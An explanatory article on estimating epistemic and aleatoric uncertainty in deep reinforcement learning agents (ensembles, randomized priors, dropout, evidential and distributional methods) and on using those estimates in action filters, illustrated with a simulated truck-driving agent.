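# Filtering a Reinforcement Learning Agent's Actions by Their Uncertainty, and What the Uncertainty Explains

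## How a reinforcement learning agent chooses actions, and why uncertainty matters

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks for this, and has produced agents that play video games from raw pixels and steer simulated trucks through highway traffic. Such an agent selects an action in every situation, even if its training covered nothing similar. Researchers have therefore begun to estimate how uncertain the agent is about each action, and to write rules, called action filters, that discard or replace actions when the uncertainty is too high. These estimates may also help explain why an agent acted as it did.

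### States, actions and returns

At each time step, the agent receives a description of its surroundings, called the state, and chooses an action. The environment then returns a number, called the reward, and moves to a new state. The rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state is its policy. *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2020) describes an agent that drives a truck on a simulated highway. The state contains the positions and speeds of the truck and of the cars within 200 metres. The agent has ten actions. It can brake hard, or it can combine one of three accelerations with staying in its lane, changing left or changing right. It earns more reward the faster it drives, loses 10 points for a collision or for leaving the road, and loses 1 point each time it starts a lane change.

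A single reward is a poor guide to whether an action was wise, because a lane change costs a point now and pays off later. The agent's goal is therefore the return, the discounted sum of rewards from the present step on:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17.

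The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy. It is an average over everything that might happen next. An agent with accurate Q-values for the best policy doesn't need to plan ahead, because it can take the action with the largest Q-value.

Q-learning estimates these values from experience. After each step the algorithm forms a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted Q-value of the best action in the new state s′, and moves the old estimate part of the way towards it:

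Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Suppose the old estimate is 5, the reward is 1 and the best Q-value in the new state is 6, with γ = 0.9 and a learning rate α of 0.1. The target is then 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, and the new estimate is 5.14. Because the target contains an estimate, a wrong Q-value in one state spreads to the states that lead to it.

### The deep Q-network and the actor-critic agent

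In its original form, Q-learning keeps a table with one entry per state and action, which is impractical when the state is an image. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the table with a neural network, which they called a deep Q-network (DQN). Its input was the last four frames of an Atari game, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. It had one output for each valid action, between 4 and 18 depending on the game, so a single pass through the network gave all the Q-values. Training adjusted the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between its Q-values and the Q-learning targets, using steps drawn at random from a memory of past play. The agent also took random actions during training, always at first and one time in ten after a million frames, so that it kept trying moves with poor estimates. The same design beat all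 earlier methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three.

Once training is over, the agent simply takes the action with the largest Q-value. In an example from *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a game has six actions, so the network outputs six Q-values, one for each action.

That works for a short list of actions, but a steering angle can take any value within a range, so there is no list to search. Actor-critic agents handle this by learning both an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates value and so shows during training whether the actor is improving. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) names PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and TD3 among the notable examples. TD3's critic is a Q-function and can rate any action in a given state, while PPO's critic rates only the state. Actor-critic methods are the more common family, but Lockwood and Si (2022),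 in *A Review of Uncertainty for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, observe that researchers generally estimate uncertainty on the critic or Q-function. A filter on an actor-critic agent usually has one proposed action to judge, whereas a DQN provides a ranking of every action.

### An output for every input

This procedure always returns an action. A neural network produces outputs for any input of the right format, and a finite list of outputs always has a largest value. Hoel and colleagues give the example of an agent trained on a one-way highway. If it is placed on a road with oncoming traffic, it will still output a decision, without any warning.

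Their input format illustrates how this happens. The network receives each car's speed relative to the truck, divided by 20 metres per second. With the truck at 25 metres per second, a slow car from the training traffic (15 metres per second) enters as −0.5 and a fast one (35) as +0.5. A car coming the other way at 25 enters as −2.5. The network multiplies −2.5 by its weights just as it would −0.5, and outputs ten Q-values. The largest may belong to hard braking, or to a lane change into the path of the car. Training fitted the network's outputs to experience only around the inputs that occurred in training, so its outputs for inputs beyond that range are extrapolated.

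Q-values do not show how much experience supports them. If the network assigns 74 to changing left and 71 to staying in lane, the gap of 3 is a prediction of how much better the lane change will turn out. The gap could be the same whether the network had trained on a million similar steps or none. Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022) point out in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* that a DQN outputs a single mean value per action and no uncertainty. They add that a PPO agent's action probabilities are no substitute for an uncertainty estimate, because policies built from standard networks are provably overconfident on extreme inputs.

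Choosing the action with the highest Q-value probably makes errors in those values more harmful. The largest of several noisy estimates tends to be one whose error is positive, and Lockwood and Si attribute the well-known overestimation of Q-values in training to this effect. For the same reason, in an unfamiliar state, where the errors are large, the agent is likely to favour whichever action the network overestimates most.

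### Two kinds of uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. For example, an agent trained only among passenger cars might meet a farm tractor with a wide trailer. There is a definite limit to how sharply the tractor can turn, but the agent's training data contains no information about it.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome. Suppose the agent approaches a junction where buildings hide the side road. Even if it has crossed ten thousand such junctions and can estimate accurately how often a car emerges, it cannot tell from what it sees whether a car is coming now.

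Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, sets out the usual way to write this split, using entropy, a measure of how unpredictable something is. Let D be the training data, Y the outcome and J the facts about the world that the data may leave open. Then, on average,

H(Y | D) = H(Y | J, D) + I(J; Y | D)

The aleatoric part, H(Y | J, D), is the unpredictability that would remain for someone who knew J. The epistemic part, I(J; Y | D), is the amount that learning J would remove. For the tractor, J includes its turning circle, and knowing that would remove much of the unpredictability. At the junction, J might be the exact traffic statistics of the side road, and someone who knew them would still have to guess.

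The boundary depends on what the agent can observe. Lockwood and Si treat it as a heuristic that varies with context, since an extra input can make apparent chance predictable. A traffic mirror opposite the hidden side road would be such an input.

The tractor and the junction need different responses. When epistemic uncertainty is high, the Q-value is little better than a guess, and so is any estimate of risk that comes from the same data. The cautious response is to use a fallback, an action chosen in advance such as braking, and to add the situation to the next round of training.

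The standard definition of epistemic uncertainty is the uncertainty that more data would remove, but Young proves that more training data of the same kind may remove none of it. In the proof, all the training data come from place A, where outcomes are fair coin flips. At place B, the outcome equals a hidden bit that has no effect on outcomes at A. Anyone predicting the outcome at B therefore remains uncertain by exactly one bit, however many observations they have from A, until they make a single observation at B.

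The one-way highway is place A. Driving another million kilometres on it would teach the agent nothing about oncoming cars. To learn about them, it needs time on a two-way road. If a small share η of the training steps comes from the unfamiliar place, the uncertainty falls, but the number of steps required grows as 1/η. For an event that occurs once in a million steps, the agent needs roughly a million training steps to noticeably reduce its uncertainty.

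Neither more experience nor a fallback helps much at the hidden junction. With more crossings, the agent can better estimate how often a car emerges, but it still can't predict whether one will emerge this time. A fallback that stops the vehicle whenever the outcome is random could leave it there indefinitely. The agent has to weigh a small chance of a collision against the time lost by waiting.

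In *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021) simulated such a junction with sparse traffic. An agent that maximised its average return drove through at full speed when it saw no crossing car, and collided in 10.8% of test runs. Another agent, trained to maximise the average over the worse half of its possible returns, slowed down before the blind corner. It collided in 0.1% of runs, but its mean crossing time was 24.0 seconds, about half again as long as the first agent's 15.8. Both collision rates are higher than they would be in real traffic, because the researchers made the simulated cars ignore the truck.

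Weighing risk in this way also works only if the agent's learned distribution of possible returns is accurate, and it may not be. *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (Prasad, 2026) tested trained agents in small Atari-style games and refuted between 40% and 95% of the strongest risk differences implied by their return distributions.

### What an action filter is

An action filter blocks a trained agent's action when the action's estimated uncertainty or risk is too high. In one simple version, the agent takes the action with the largest Q-value among those whose estimate u(s, a) is below a preset limit c. If no action qualifies, the fallback takes over. The filter changes only the final choice of action, not the network's weights or Q-values. Hoel and colleagues used this kind of filter for a highway agent, with the disagreement among ten networks as u. When the agent faced oncoming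 vehicles, u rose to more than ten times the limit.

An illegal-action mask also removes actions, but only those that the rules of a game or the design of a machine forbid. It needs no estimate, because someone has already written the rules down. Mnih and colleagues got the same effect by giving their network outputs only for the valid actions of each game. A mask does not protect against the oncoming car, because changing lanes in front of it is a legal input to the simulator. The highway simulation did not even mask lane changes off the edge of the road, so the agent had to learn to avoid them from the 10-point penalty.

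A formally verified shield is much more ambitious. Its builders start with a mathematical model of the environment and a safety requirement, for example that the truck can always stop before reaching the vehicle ahead. They then prove that blocking certain actions ensures the requirement is met in every situation the model allows. The guarantee holds no matter how badly the agent has learned, as long as the model matches the real road.

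An uncertainty filter offers no such proof, because it relies on a learned estimate that can fail in the situations the filter is meant to catch. Its advantage is that nobody has to write a model of traffic first. Hoel and colleagues expect that a real vehicle would still need a separate safety layer underneath the agent, and suggest that the filter could reduce how often that layer has to step in.

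### From Bayesian Q-learning to deep networks

Researchers first used uncertainty about Q-values as a reason to try an action. In *Bayesian Q-learning*, Dearden, Friedman and Russell (1998) replaced each stored Q-value with a probability distribution, described by four numbers per state and action. During exploration, uncertainty counted in an action's favour because the action might turn out better than the current favourite. Strens (2000) used that work as his baseline and moved the uncertainty into the parameters of a model of the environment. In *Exploring Uncertainty in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Antonov and Dayan (2024) credit Bayesian Q-learning with very efficient exploration but note its strong assumptions, including that returns follow a bell curve. DQN (2013) replaced the table of Q-values with a neural network and dropped the distributions. Osband and colleagues brought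 back a form of them in 2016, again for exploration, using disagreement among a network's ten sets of outputs as a stand-in for uncertainty. A filter instead treats high epistemic uncertainty as a reason to hold an action back, because a mistake after training can cause a collision. *SEVI* (2026) applies this idea to physical robots. A recovery policy takes over when the robot's next move looks unsafe, such as one that could destabilise a stack of blocks, and the experiments test whether epistemic uncertainty improves that switch beyond what predicted risk achieves alone.

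## Estimating what the agent does not know from disagreement between networks

A filter on epistemic uncertainty compares an estimate of that uncertainty with a limit, but a single network's Q-values do not provide such an estimate. The most common solution is to train several networks on the same task. Training brings their Q-values closer together in situations with plenty of data, but the values can still differ elsewhere, so their spread can serve as a measure of how little the agent knows.

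### Bootstrapped ensembles

The bootstrap is a statistical technique for finding out how much an estimate depends on the particular data behind it. A statistician draws many random samples from the data set, recomputes the estimate on each one and looks at how far the results differ. Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, applied this to the deep Q-network. Their agent has K Q-functions, the members of an ensemble, and learns as follows:

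1. At the start of each training episode (one game, for example), the agent picks one member at random.
2. It takes that member's highest-valued action at every step until the episode ends.
3. It stores each step in its replay memory with K random flags, one per member. A flag is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0.
4. Member k learns only from the steps whose k-th flag is 1. With p = 0.5, each member trains on about half of the data, and any two members have about a quarter of it in common.
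5. Each member learns towards its own target, r + γ max Qₖ(s′, a′), which comes from an older copy of its own weights.

The agent uses the same ensemble member for a whole episode so that it can follow an unexplored route to the end. A version that drew a new member at every step was ineffective on test problems made of long chains of states.

After training, the agent can use all the members at once. It takes their mean Q̄(s, a) as the Q-value and their variance as the uncertainty:

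σ²(s, a) = (1/K) Σ [Qₖ(s, a) − Q̄(s, a)]²

Suppose five members rate a lane change at 73, 74, 74, 74 and 75. The mean is 74 and the standard deviation is about 0.6. In an unfamiliar state, they might rate it at 40, 61, 74, 95 and 100. The mean is still 74, but the standard deviation is about 22.

Osband, Blundell and colleagues wanted to improve exploration, but they also noted that measuring what the agent does not know could be crucial where a poorly understood action is dangerous. When the networks in their ensemble voted on each move in Atari games, they agreed at clearly critical moments and differed at less important ones. Hoel and colleagues' highway filter uses such an ensemble, and their later EQN algorithm also estimates how widely the returns may vary.

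The members of the Atari agent were less separate than in the five steps. To save computation, they were ten "heads", sets of final layers on top of one shared network. The researchers also set p to 1 because the scores hardly depended on it, so every head trained on the same data. The heads differed only in their random starting weights and their separate targets. This was enough for exploration, and the agent reached human-level scores about 30% faster on average than an ordinary DQN. But good exploration is weak evidence that the variance is right in an unfamiliar state, and the researchers warned that random starting weights would produce too little diversity in some settings.

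### Accidental agreement and randomized priors

The appendix to *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) shows how an ensemble's spread can understate uncertainty, using eleven data points with inputs from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2. The correct output is 5 for the last point and 0 for all the others. An ensemble whose members all train on the full data fits the points exactly and has almost no spread anywhere, even far outside the range of the data. Random resampling adds spread on the right, because some members train without the point whose value is 5. It adds none on the left, where every possible sample consists of zeros, so every member learns zero and extends it indefinitely.

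The same can happen to a driving agent. If every training run was on a quiet road and ended without a collision, all the networks may predict returns that imply safe driving on a busy road. They agree because they were trained on the same data, which includes no busy roads, and extrapolate from it in similar ways. A filter based on their disagreement would wrongly treat the agent's uncertainty as low.

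Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, in the main text of *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a simple correction. Each member becomes the sum of a trainable network fₖ and a second network pₖ, which has random weights that never change:

Qₖ(s, a) = fₖ(s, a) + β pₖ(s, a)

The constant β sets the strength of the fixed part, called the prior because it expresses a guess that does not come from the data. Training adjusts the trainable part, fₖ, so that the whole sum matches the target. Suppose β is 3 and the right Q-value in a familiar state is 10. If the priors of two members output 2 and −1 there, their trainable parts have to learn 10 − 6 = 4 and 10 + 3 = 13 for both sums to equal 10. Suppose the priors output −2 and 3 in an unfamiliar state. No training example has taught the trainable parts to compensate for these outputs. If those parts stay at 4 and 13, the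 sums are −2 and 22, so the members disagree where the data are missing.

The researchers proved that, for linear models with bell-curve noise, this procedure samples from the exact Bayesian posterior (the distribution that probability theory prescribes given the prior and the data) if suitable noise is added to the training data. No such proof covers deep networks, so the evidence there is experimental. In one test, an agent had to move right at every one of N steps to earn a reward, and each of those moves except the last carried a small penalty. An agent that explores at random needs on the order of 2ᴺ episodes to earn the reward. The researchers compared ensembles with no prior, with weights held close to their starting values, and with added prior networks. Only the ensemble with added prior networks kept learning at a manageable rate as N grew to 60.

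The value of β affected learning in a harder task, where a cart has to swing a hanging pole upright and receives a small penalty for moving. Agents with a small β settled early on standing still and earned no reward. Agents with a large β learned more slowly because the trainable networks first had to cancel the priors. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) found a similar asymmetry when testing a related method. Too small a prior variance could prevent learning altogether, while even a very large one did no harm in that test.

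If β is too small, the members stay close together in unfamiliar states, and the filter lets their actions through. If β is too large, the priors still affect the members' predictions in familiar states, and the filter blocks routine actions, at least until the members have trained for longer. The right β also depends on the scale of the returns. A difference of 1 between priors is large if returns lie between 0 and 2, but negligible if returns are around 100.

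### Uncertainty that comes from later states

The Q-value of an action depends on everything that follows the action, so the uncertainty of the Q-value should too. Suppose a truck has taken the same motorway exit thousands of times in training, but nearly all of those episodes stopped at the end of the ramp, just before a two-way road. A local novelty score, which measures only how unusual the current state and action are, would be low for taking the exit, even though most of the return depends on the two-way road, where the agent has little experience.

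An ensemble can carry this uncertainty backwards through the Q-learning target, also called the Bellman target. Suppose three members value the two-way road at 2, 10 and 18, the ramp brings no reward, and γ is 0.9. If each member learns from its own target, they value the exit at 1.8, 9 and 16.2, so they still disagree. If all three learn from the average target, they all value it at 9 and no longer disagree. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer proved more generally that an estimate trained by squared error on an independent, uncertain target ends up with the target's mean and no uncertainty. This is why every member of a bootstrapped ensemble has its own target.

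O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, wrote the backward flow as an equation. Let w(s, a) be the local uncertainty, which comes from limited data about the immediate reward and the next state. Without discounting, the total is

u(s, a) = w(s, a) + expected u(s′, a′)

The expectation is over the next states and actions under the agent's policy. If no state can recur within an episode and rewards are bounded, u is a conservative estimate, at least as large as the true variance of the Q-value.

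An agent should estimate the uncertainty of a chain of rewards by adding up variances. Consider two actions that the agent has tried n times each. One leads to a single reward with variance σ², the other to a chain of H smaller rewards with variance σ²/H each. The values of both actions are equally uncertain, with variance σ²/n. An agent that adds up standard deviations along the chain gets σ√(H/n) instead of σ/√n. With ten steps, the longer route looks about three times as uncertain as the shorter one. An exploring agent would waste time on it, and a filter would block it without good reason.

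The exact variance is smaller than this bound. *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) derives an equation for it under similar assumptions. The equation subtracts randomness that a tighter bound, published by Zhou and colleagues in 2020, still includes as lack of knowledge. This subtraction can make a state's local uncertainty negative, and in the paper's small example it is −0.6 at the starting state s₀. About 65% of the time, s₀ leads to a state s₂ whose value has a variance of 25.0. The variance at s₀ is therefore about 0.65 × 25.0 − 0.6, or 15.7, and nearly all of it comes from s₂. The 2020 bound gives 21.3.

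### Monte Carlo dropout

An ensemble of separate networks multiplies the computation needed for training. Dropout seemed to offer a way to avoid this. During training, it switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step, so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Normally all the units stay on after training, but Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016, continues the random switching. The agent passes the same state through one network several times, with different units off each time, and takes the spread of the resulting Q-values as its uncertainty.

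The trouble is that this spread need not shrink as data accumulate. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer proved that copying every training example any number of times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. The agent therefore cannot distinguish an outcome it observed once from one it observed a thousand times. They also worked out the simplest case, a linear network that estimates an average from d units, each of which stays on with probability q:

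standard deviation = mean × √[(1 − q)/(dq)]

With 100 units and q = 0.5, the standard deviation is a tenth of the mean whether there have been ten observations or ten million, so a filter on the standard deviation divided by the mean would be useless here.

Deep networks are not linear, and later variants improve the approximation by learning the dropout rate from the data. But Osband, Blundell and colleagues also got poor results from dropout in an ordinary network trained on twenty data points. The spread of its predictions fell almost to zero near the points despite the noise in the data, and the predictions behaved oddly in a gap between the points. Dropout also handles later states badly, because the target comes from a network with random units switched off rather than from one consistent member of an ensemble. Dropout is probably the weakest of the common uncertainty estimates for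 filtering actions.

### Evidential regression

Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, dispensed with sampling altogether. Their network makes a single pass and outputs four numbers, (m, ν, α, β), which describe a whole family of possible bell curves for the target y:

- y has an unknown mean μ and an unknown variance σ².
- μ itself follows a bell curve around m, with variance σ²/ν.
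- σ² follows an inverse-gamma distribution, a standard choice for unknown variances, with shape α and scale β.

This β describes noise in the target and has no connection with the prior scale β in a randomized-prior ensemble. The prediction is m. The aleatoric variance, the average value of σ², is β/(α − 1). The epistemic variance, the uncertainty about μ, is

β / [ν(α − 1)]

One can think of ν as the number of imaginary observations behind the predicted mean. With α = 3 and β = 2, the aleatoric variance is 1, while the epistemic variance falls from 10 at ν = 0.1 to 0.25 at ν = 4.

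Training teaches the network to give the actual target a high probability, and adds a penalty, λ|y − m|(2ν + α), which is largest when the network's error is large and its outputs indicate a lot of evidence. On the curve y = x³ with noise, the epistemic variance grew outside the range of the training data, as expected. *SEVI* uses the same four outputs for the critic that judges a robot's next move, but this critic predicts the risk of a violation instead of the return.

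### Does the evidential variance measure lack of knowledge?

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin, 2022) shows that the data cannot determine how the method splits uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. The probability of the data depends on ν and β only through β(1 + ν)/ν, so very different pairs fit equally well. For example, when α = 2, the pair ν = 9 and β = 1.8 gives an aleatoric variance of 1.8 and an epistemic variance of 0.2, while ν = 1/9 and β = 0.2 swaps the two variances. Both pairs give every possible target the same probability. Only the penalty distinguishes between them, and it pushes ν down whatever the data.

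To find out why the method works at all, the researchers repeated the cubic experiment 50 times and followed ν during training. Large errors push ν down quickly, and the errors of the first few rounds largely determine where it ends up. The "epistemic" variance therefore tracks how fast the network learned each part of the curve, which is often related to a lack of data but is a different quantity. The network also separated the two kinds of uncertainty incorrectly. The noise had a standard deviation of 3 everywhere, but the network's aleatoric estimate peaked at about 0.7. Where the noise level varies, the epistemic estimate includes some of the noise, so a filter could mistake an unpredictable situation for an unfamiliar one.

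Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, extended the criticism to classification and the prediction of counts. They compared evidential uncertainty estimates with how much an ordinary network's estimate would vary over fresh training sets of the same size, and found that the two did not match. They accept that many uses need only a ranking. Detecting unfamiliar inputs, for instance, requires only that they tend to receive higher uncertainty scores than familiar ones.

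The strongest recent defence of evidential learning changes what the method is said to measure. In *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) separate uncertainty about a network's weights from uncertainty about the outcome probabilities for a given input. An evidential network has a single set of weights, so it leaves out uncertainty about them. They show that its output behaves like a proper Bayesian measure of uncertainty about the outcome probabilities, but they agree with the critics that it doesn't fall to zero even with unlimited data. Their analysis covers classification, which leaves the regression problem open. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which models how people click on ranked search results, uses evidential learning with extra safeguards but treats it only as a useful heuristic.

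For filters too, epistemic variance seems best read as a ranking rather than an absolute amount. *SEVI* trained its critic on 10%, 50% and 100% of 200 recorded robot runs and tested each version on the same 50 new runs. The epistemic variance fell steadily as the training data grew. This supports the ranking, which even people who criticize these estimates accept, but is little evidence that the absolute size is right. A filter can work with a ranking if its designers set the limit on separate data, as *SEVI* did with 50 successful and 50 failed runs. They would probably need to set it again after changing λ or the length of training, since either can shift the variance even when the data stay the same.

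Another weakness of this kind of critic is that its target includes the predicted mean at the next state but not the epistemic variance there. By the argument about independent targets, an action the agent has practised often could still receive a low variance even if it leads towards unfamiliar states. The critic's errors may be larger in those states and indirectly raise the action's variance, but nothing in the equations guarantees this.

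### What the estimates cost, and cheaper versions

Ten separate networks need about ten times the training and memory of one, though they can run in parallel. Randomized priors add ten more networks, which need no training but still have to run at every decision. In the shared design of Osband, Blundell and colleagues, ten heads took less than 20% longer to train than an ordinary DQN, but heads on a shared body tend to be more alike than separate networks.

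*Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Luu and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise, first published in 2024, for agents that learn from a fixed data set. All the members share one weight matrix W in each layer. Member k also has two small vectors, vₖ and sₖ, and multiplies each entry of W by the matching entry of the matrix vₖsₖᵀ. A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,536 shared weights. The vectors for ten members add 5,120 numbers, whereas ten separate layers would need 655,360 weights in total. One round of training took 17.8 seconds, compared with 103 seconds for an earlier method with separate networks. Part of that speedup came from other changes, such as updating the policy less often.

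All the members learn towards the same target, built from the lowest of their Q-values at the next state. This lowers the Q-values of actions that lead to uncertain futures, which makes the agent cautious about them. But the shared target also removes disagreement about later states, so a filter that uses only the spread between members would miss some of the uncertainty about those states.

*Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation* (Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt, 2023) uses a single network and estimates how uncertain each of its weights is. The agent records how strongly each weight affects the fit to the data. Weights with little effect could take many values without contradicting the data, so the agent varies them more when it draws a random version of the network. Several such versions can serve as an ensemble. The paper points out that an ordinary target leaves out uncertainty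 about the later value, and it uses sampled returns instead. The method needs one extra gradient calculation per training step, and it matched bootstrapped DQN on Deep Sea, a standard exploration test. It treats the weights as independent of one another, which is a crude approximation for a deep network.

| Method | Networks | Passes per decision | Training cost | Later uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
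| Separate ensemble with priors | K trained, K fixed | 2K, in parallel if possible | About K times one network | Carried over by separate targets |
| Shared body with K heads | One body, K heads | 1 | Under 20% above DQN for K = 10 | Carried over by separate targets |
| Shared matrix with small vectors | One, plus two vectors per member and layer | 1, on K copies of the input | Close to one network | Lowers Q-values, but the spread misses part of it |
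| Monte Carlo dropout | One | One per random selection of units | About one network | Poorly carried over |
| Evidential regression | One, with four outputs | 1 | About one network | Not part of *SEVI*'s target |
| Epistemic value estimation | One, plus one number per weight | One per sampled network | One extra gradient calculation per step | Carried over by sampled targets |

The number of passes seems to matter little for a small critic on a robot that acts ten times a second. On the real robot, *SEVI*'s evential critic took 2.60 milliseconds per decision, dropout 4.21 and an ensemble 8.23, compared with 2.40 for a critic with no uncertainty estimate. Even the ensemble used less than a tenth of the 100 milliseconds available for each decision. The time saved matters more for a faster controller or a larger network. For a small critic, the stronger argument against an ensemble is the computation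 needed to train it and the memory needed to store it.

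## Estimating how widely outcomes may vary from return distributions

Disagreement between networks indicates how little an agent knows about an action's average return, but not how far a single outcome may fall from that average. Suppose waiting at a junction always brings a return of 8, while driving on brings 10 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. Both actions have a Q-value of 8, and the networks in an ensemble will agree on this value if they have enough experience of both. To tell the actions apart, the agent needs each one's return distribution, which distributional reinforcement learning aims to learn.

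### The random return

Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, treated the return as a random variable, Z(s, a). Its mean is the Q-value, and it has its own Bellman equation:

Z(s, a) = R + γZ(S′, A′)

The equals sign means that both sides have the same probability distribution. The reward R, the next state S′ and action A′, and the return from then on can all be random. Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.9, and the return from the next state is 10 with probability 3/4 and −10 with probability 1/4. The target for the current action is then 10 with probability 3/4 and −8 with probability 1/4. Its mean is 5.5, which is also the ordinary Q-learning target.

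If the policy stays the same, repeated updates bring Z ever closer to the true return distribution. This is not guaranteed when the agent improves its policy as it learns. Bellemare and colleagues give an example with two actions that each have a mean return of 0. One always returns 0, and the other returns 1 or −1 with equal probability. Depending on how the agent breaks the tie, its target can switch between them forever. The Q-value of the previous state stays at 0, but the variance alternates between 0 and 1. Bellemare and colleagues leave open whether this happens in practice. If it did, whether a filter allows an action could depend on when training stopped.

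### Fixed bins: C51

A network cannot output an arbitrary distribution, so each algorithm needs a simplified form. C51, which Bellemare and colleagues introduced in the same paper, uses 51 fixed returns, or bins, spaced 0.4 apart from −10 to 10. For each action, the network outputs the probability of every bin. The update has three steps:

1. The algorithm moves each bin z of the next state's distribution to r + γz.
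2. The new position usually falls between two bins, so the algorithm splits the probability between them, with more going to the nearer one.
3. Training adjusts the network's probabilities towards the result.

For example, with no reward and γ = 0.9, the bin at 5.2 moves to 4.68, so 70% of its probability goes to the bin at 4.8 and 30% to the bin at 4.4. Probability that lands below −10 or above 10 goes to the bin at that end.

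The agent still chose the action with the highest mean return, yet its median score over 57 Atari games was 178% of the human level, compared with 79% for DQN. The distributions also contained information that a Q-value does not show. In one *Space Invaders* scene, three actions would have made the agent fire too early and eventually lose the game. Their distributions gave substantial probability to a return of 0, whereas a Q-value would have averaged the returns from losing and surviving into one that never occurs.

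The splitting step preserves the mean but adds variance. In the example, a return known to be exactly 4.68 is split between 4.4 and 4.8. Each update adds at most 0.04 to the variance, but the additions build up along a chain of states. With γ = 0.99, the total added variance can reach about 2, a standard deviation of 1.4, even if nothing in the environment is random. Bellemare and colleagues found broad, often bell-shaped distributions in deterministic Atari games, and they suspected that discounting combined with fixed bins was the cause.

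### Adjustable quantiles: QR-DQN and IQN

Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017) reversed this design in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*. Their algorithm, QR-DQN, fixes the probabilities and learns the returns, so designers no longer have to guess the range of returns in advance. For each action, the network outputs N returns, each with probability 1/N. With N = 4, these are estimates of the quantiles at 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8, the midpoints of four equal slices of the distribution. If an action returns −10 a quarter of the time and 10 otherwise, the correct output is (−10, 10, 10, 10).

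The network learns these values by quantile regression. For an estimate q of the quantile at level τ and an observed return z, the loss is

ρ_τ(z − q) = (z − q)(τ − 1[z < q])

where 1[z < q] is 1 if the return is below the estimate and 0 otherwise. An estimate that is too low costs τ times the gap, and one that is too high costs 1 − τ times the gap. (The QR-DQN paper's prose swaps the two weights, but its formula has them this way round.) At τ = 1/8, an overestimate costs seven times as much as an underestimate of the same size. This pushes q down until only an eighth of the returns lie below it.

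During training, QR-DQN compares each of the N estimates with each of the N target values r + γqⱼ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action with the highest mean estimate in the next state s′. Its best version had a median Atari score 33% above C51's.

That version used a smoothed loss, the quantile Huber loss, which squares errors smaller than a constant κ. Smoothing makes training more stable but can narrow the learned distribution. With squared errors, the loss yields expectiles instead of quantiles. Expectiles depend on how far the returns are from the estimate, as well as how many lie on each side of it. Suppose an action returns −5 or 5 with equal probability, so the true variance is 25. If κ is 10, every error is squared, and the estimates that minimize the loss are spread evenly between −5 and 5, with a variance of only 8.3. Hoel and colleagues used κ = 10 in their junction experiments, where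 crossing earned 10 and a collision cost 10. A variance limit chosen by trial and error can compensate for such a difference in scale, but it then doesn't correspond directly to the variance of real returns.

*Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) removed the fixed list of levels. An implicit quantile network (IQN) takes the level τ as an extra input and outputs the matching quantile Z_τ(s, a) for every action. Training draws levels at random between 0 and 1. To estimate a Q-value, the agent draws several levels and averages the outputs. The number of outputs no longer limits the detail of the distribution, although the size of the network and the amount of training still do. IQN scored well above QR-DQN on Atari and nearly matched Rainbow, an agent that combined several improvements to DQN.

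The basic quantile methods do not force their outputs to stay in order, so a network may put its 30% quantile above its 40% quantile. *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) lists later versions that enforce the order. It also describes a network by Jullien and colleagues (2025) that learns quantiles and expectiles together and provably converges to the true distribution as the number of both grows without limit.

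### Why a wide distribution does not show a lack of knowledge

Bellemare and colleagues stress that Z describes randomness in the agent's interactions with its environment, not uncertainty about the environment. At the hidden junction, for example, the distribution should stay wide no matter how many times the agent has crossed it. The distribution can also be narrow where the agent lacks experience. If every training run ended with a return close to 10, the network may extrapolate a narrow distribution around 10 to a road the agent has never been on.

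The width of a learned distribution can also mix chance with the network's lack of knowledge. Kanazawa, Wang and Gupta (2022) point out in *Distributional Actor-Critic Ensemble for Uncertainty-Aware Continuous Control* that this can happen early in training. According to Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the problem persists after training for unfamiliar inputs, because each quantile output has its own error and these errors can push the outputs apart. A single network that outputs (−3, 4, 9, 12) in an unfamiliar state may have learned about a real risk or may just be extrapolating badly, and the four numbers are not enough to tell which.

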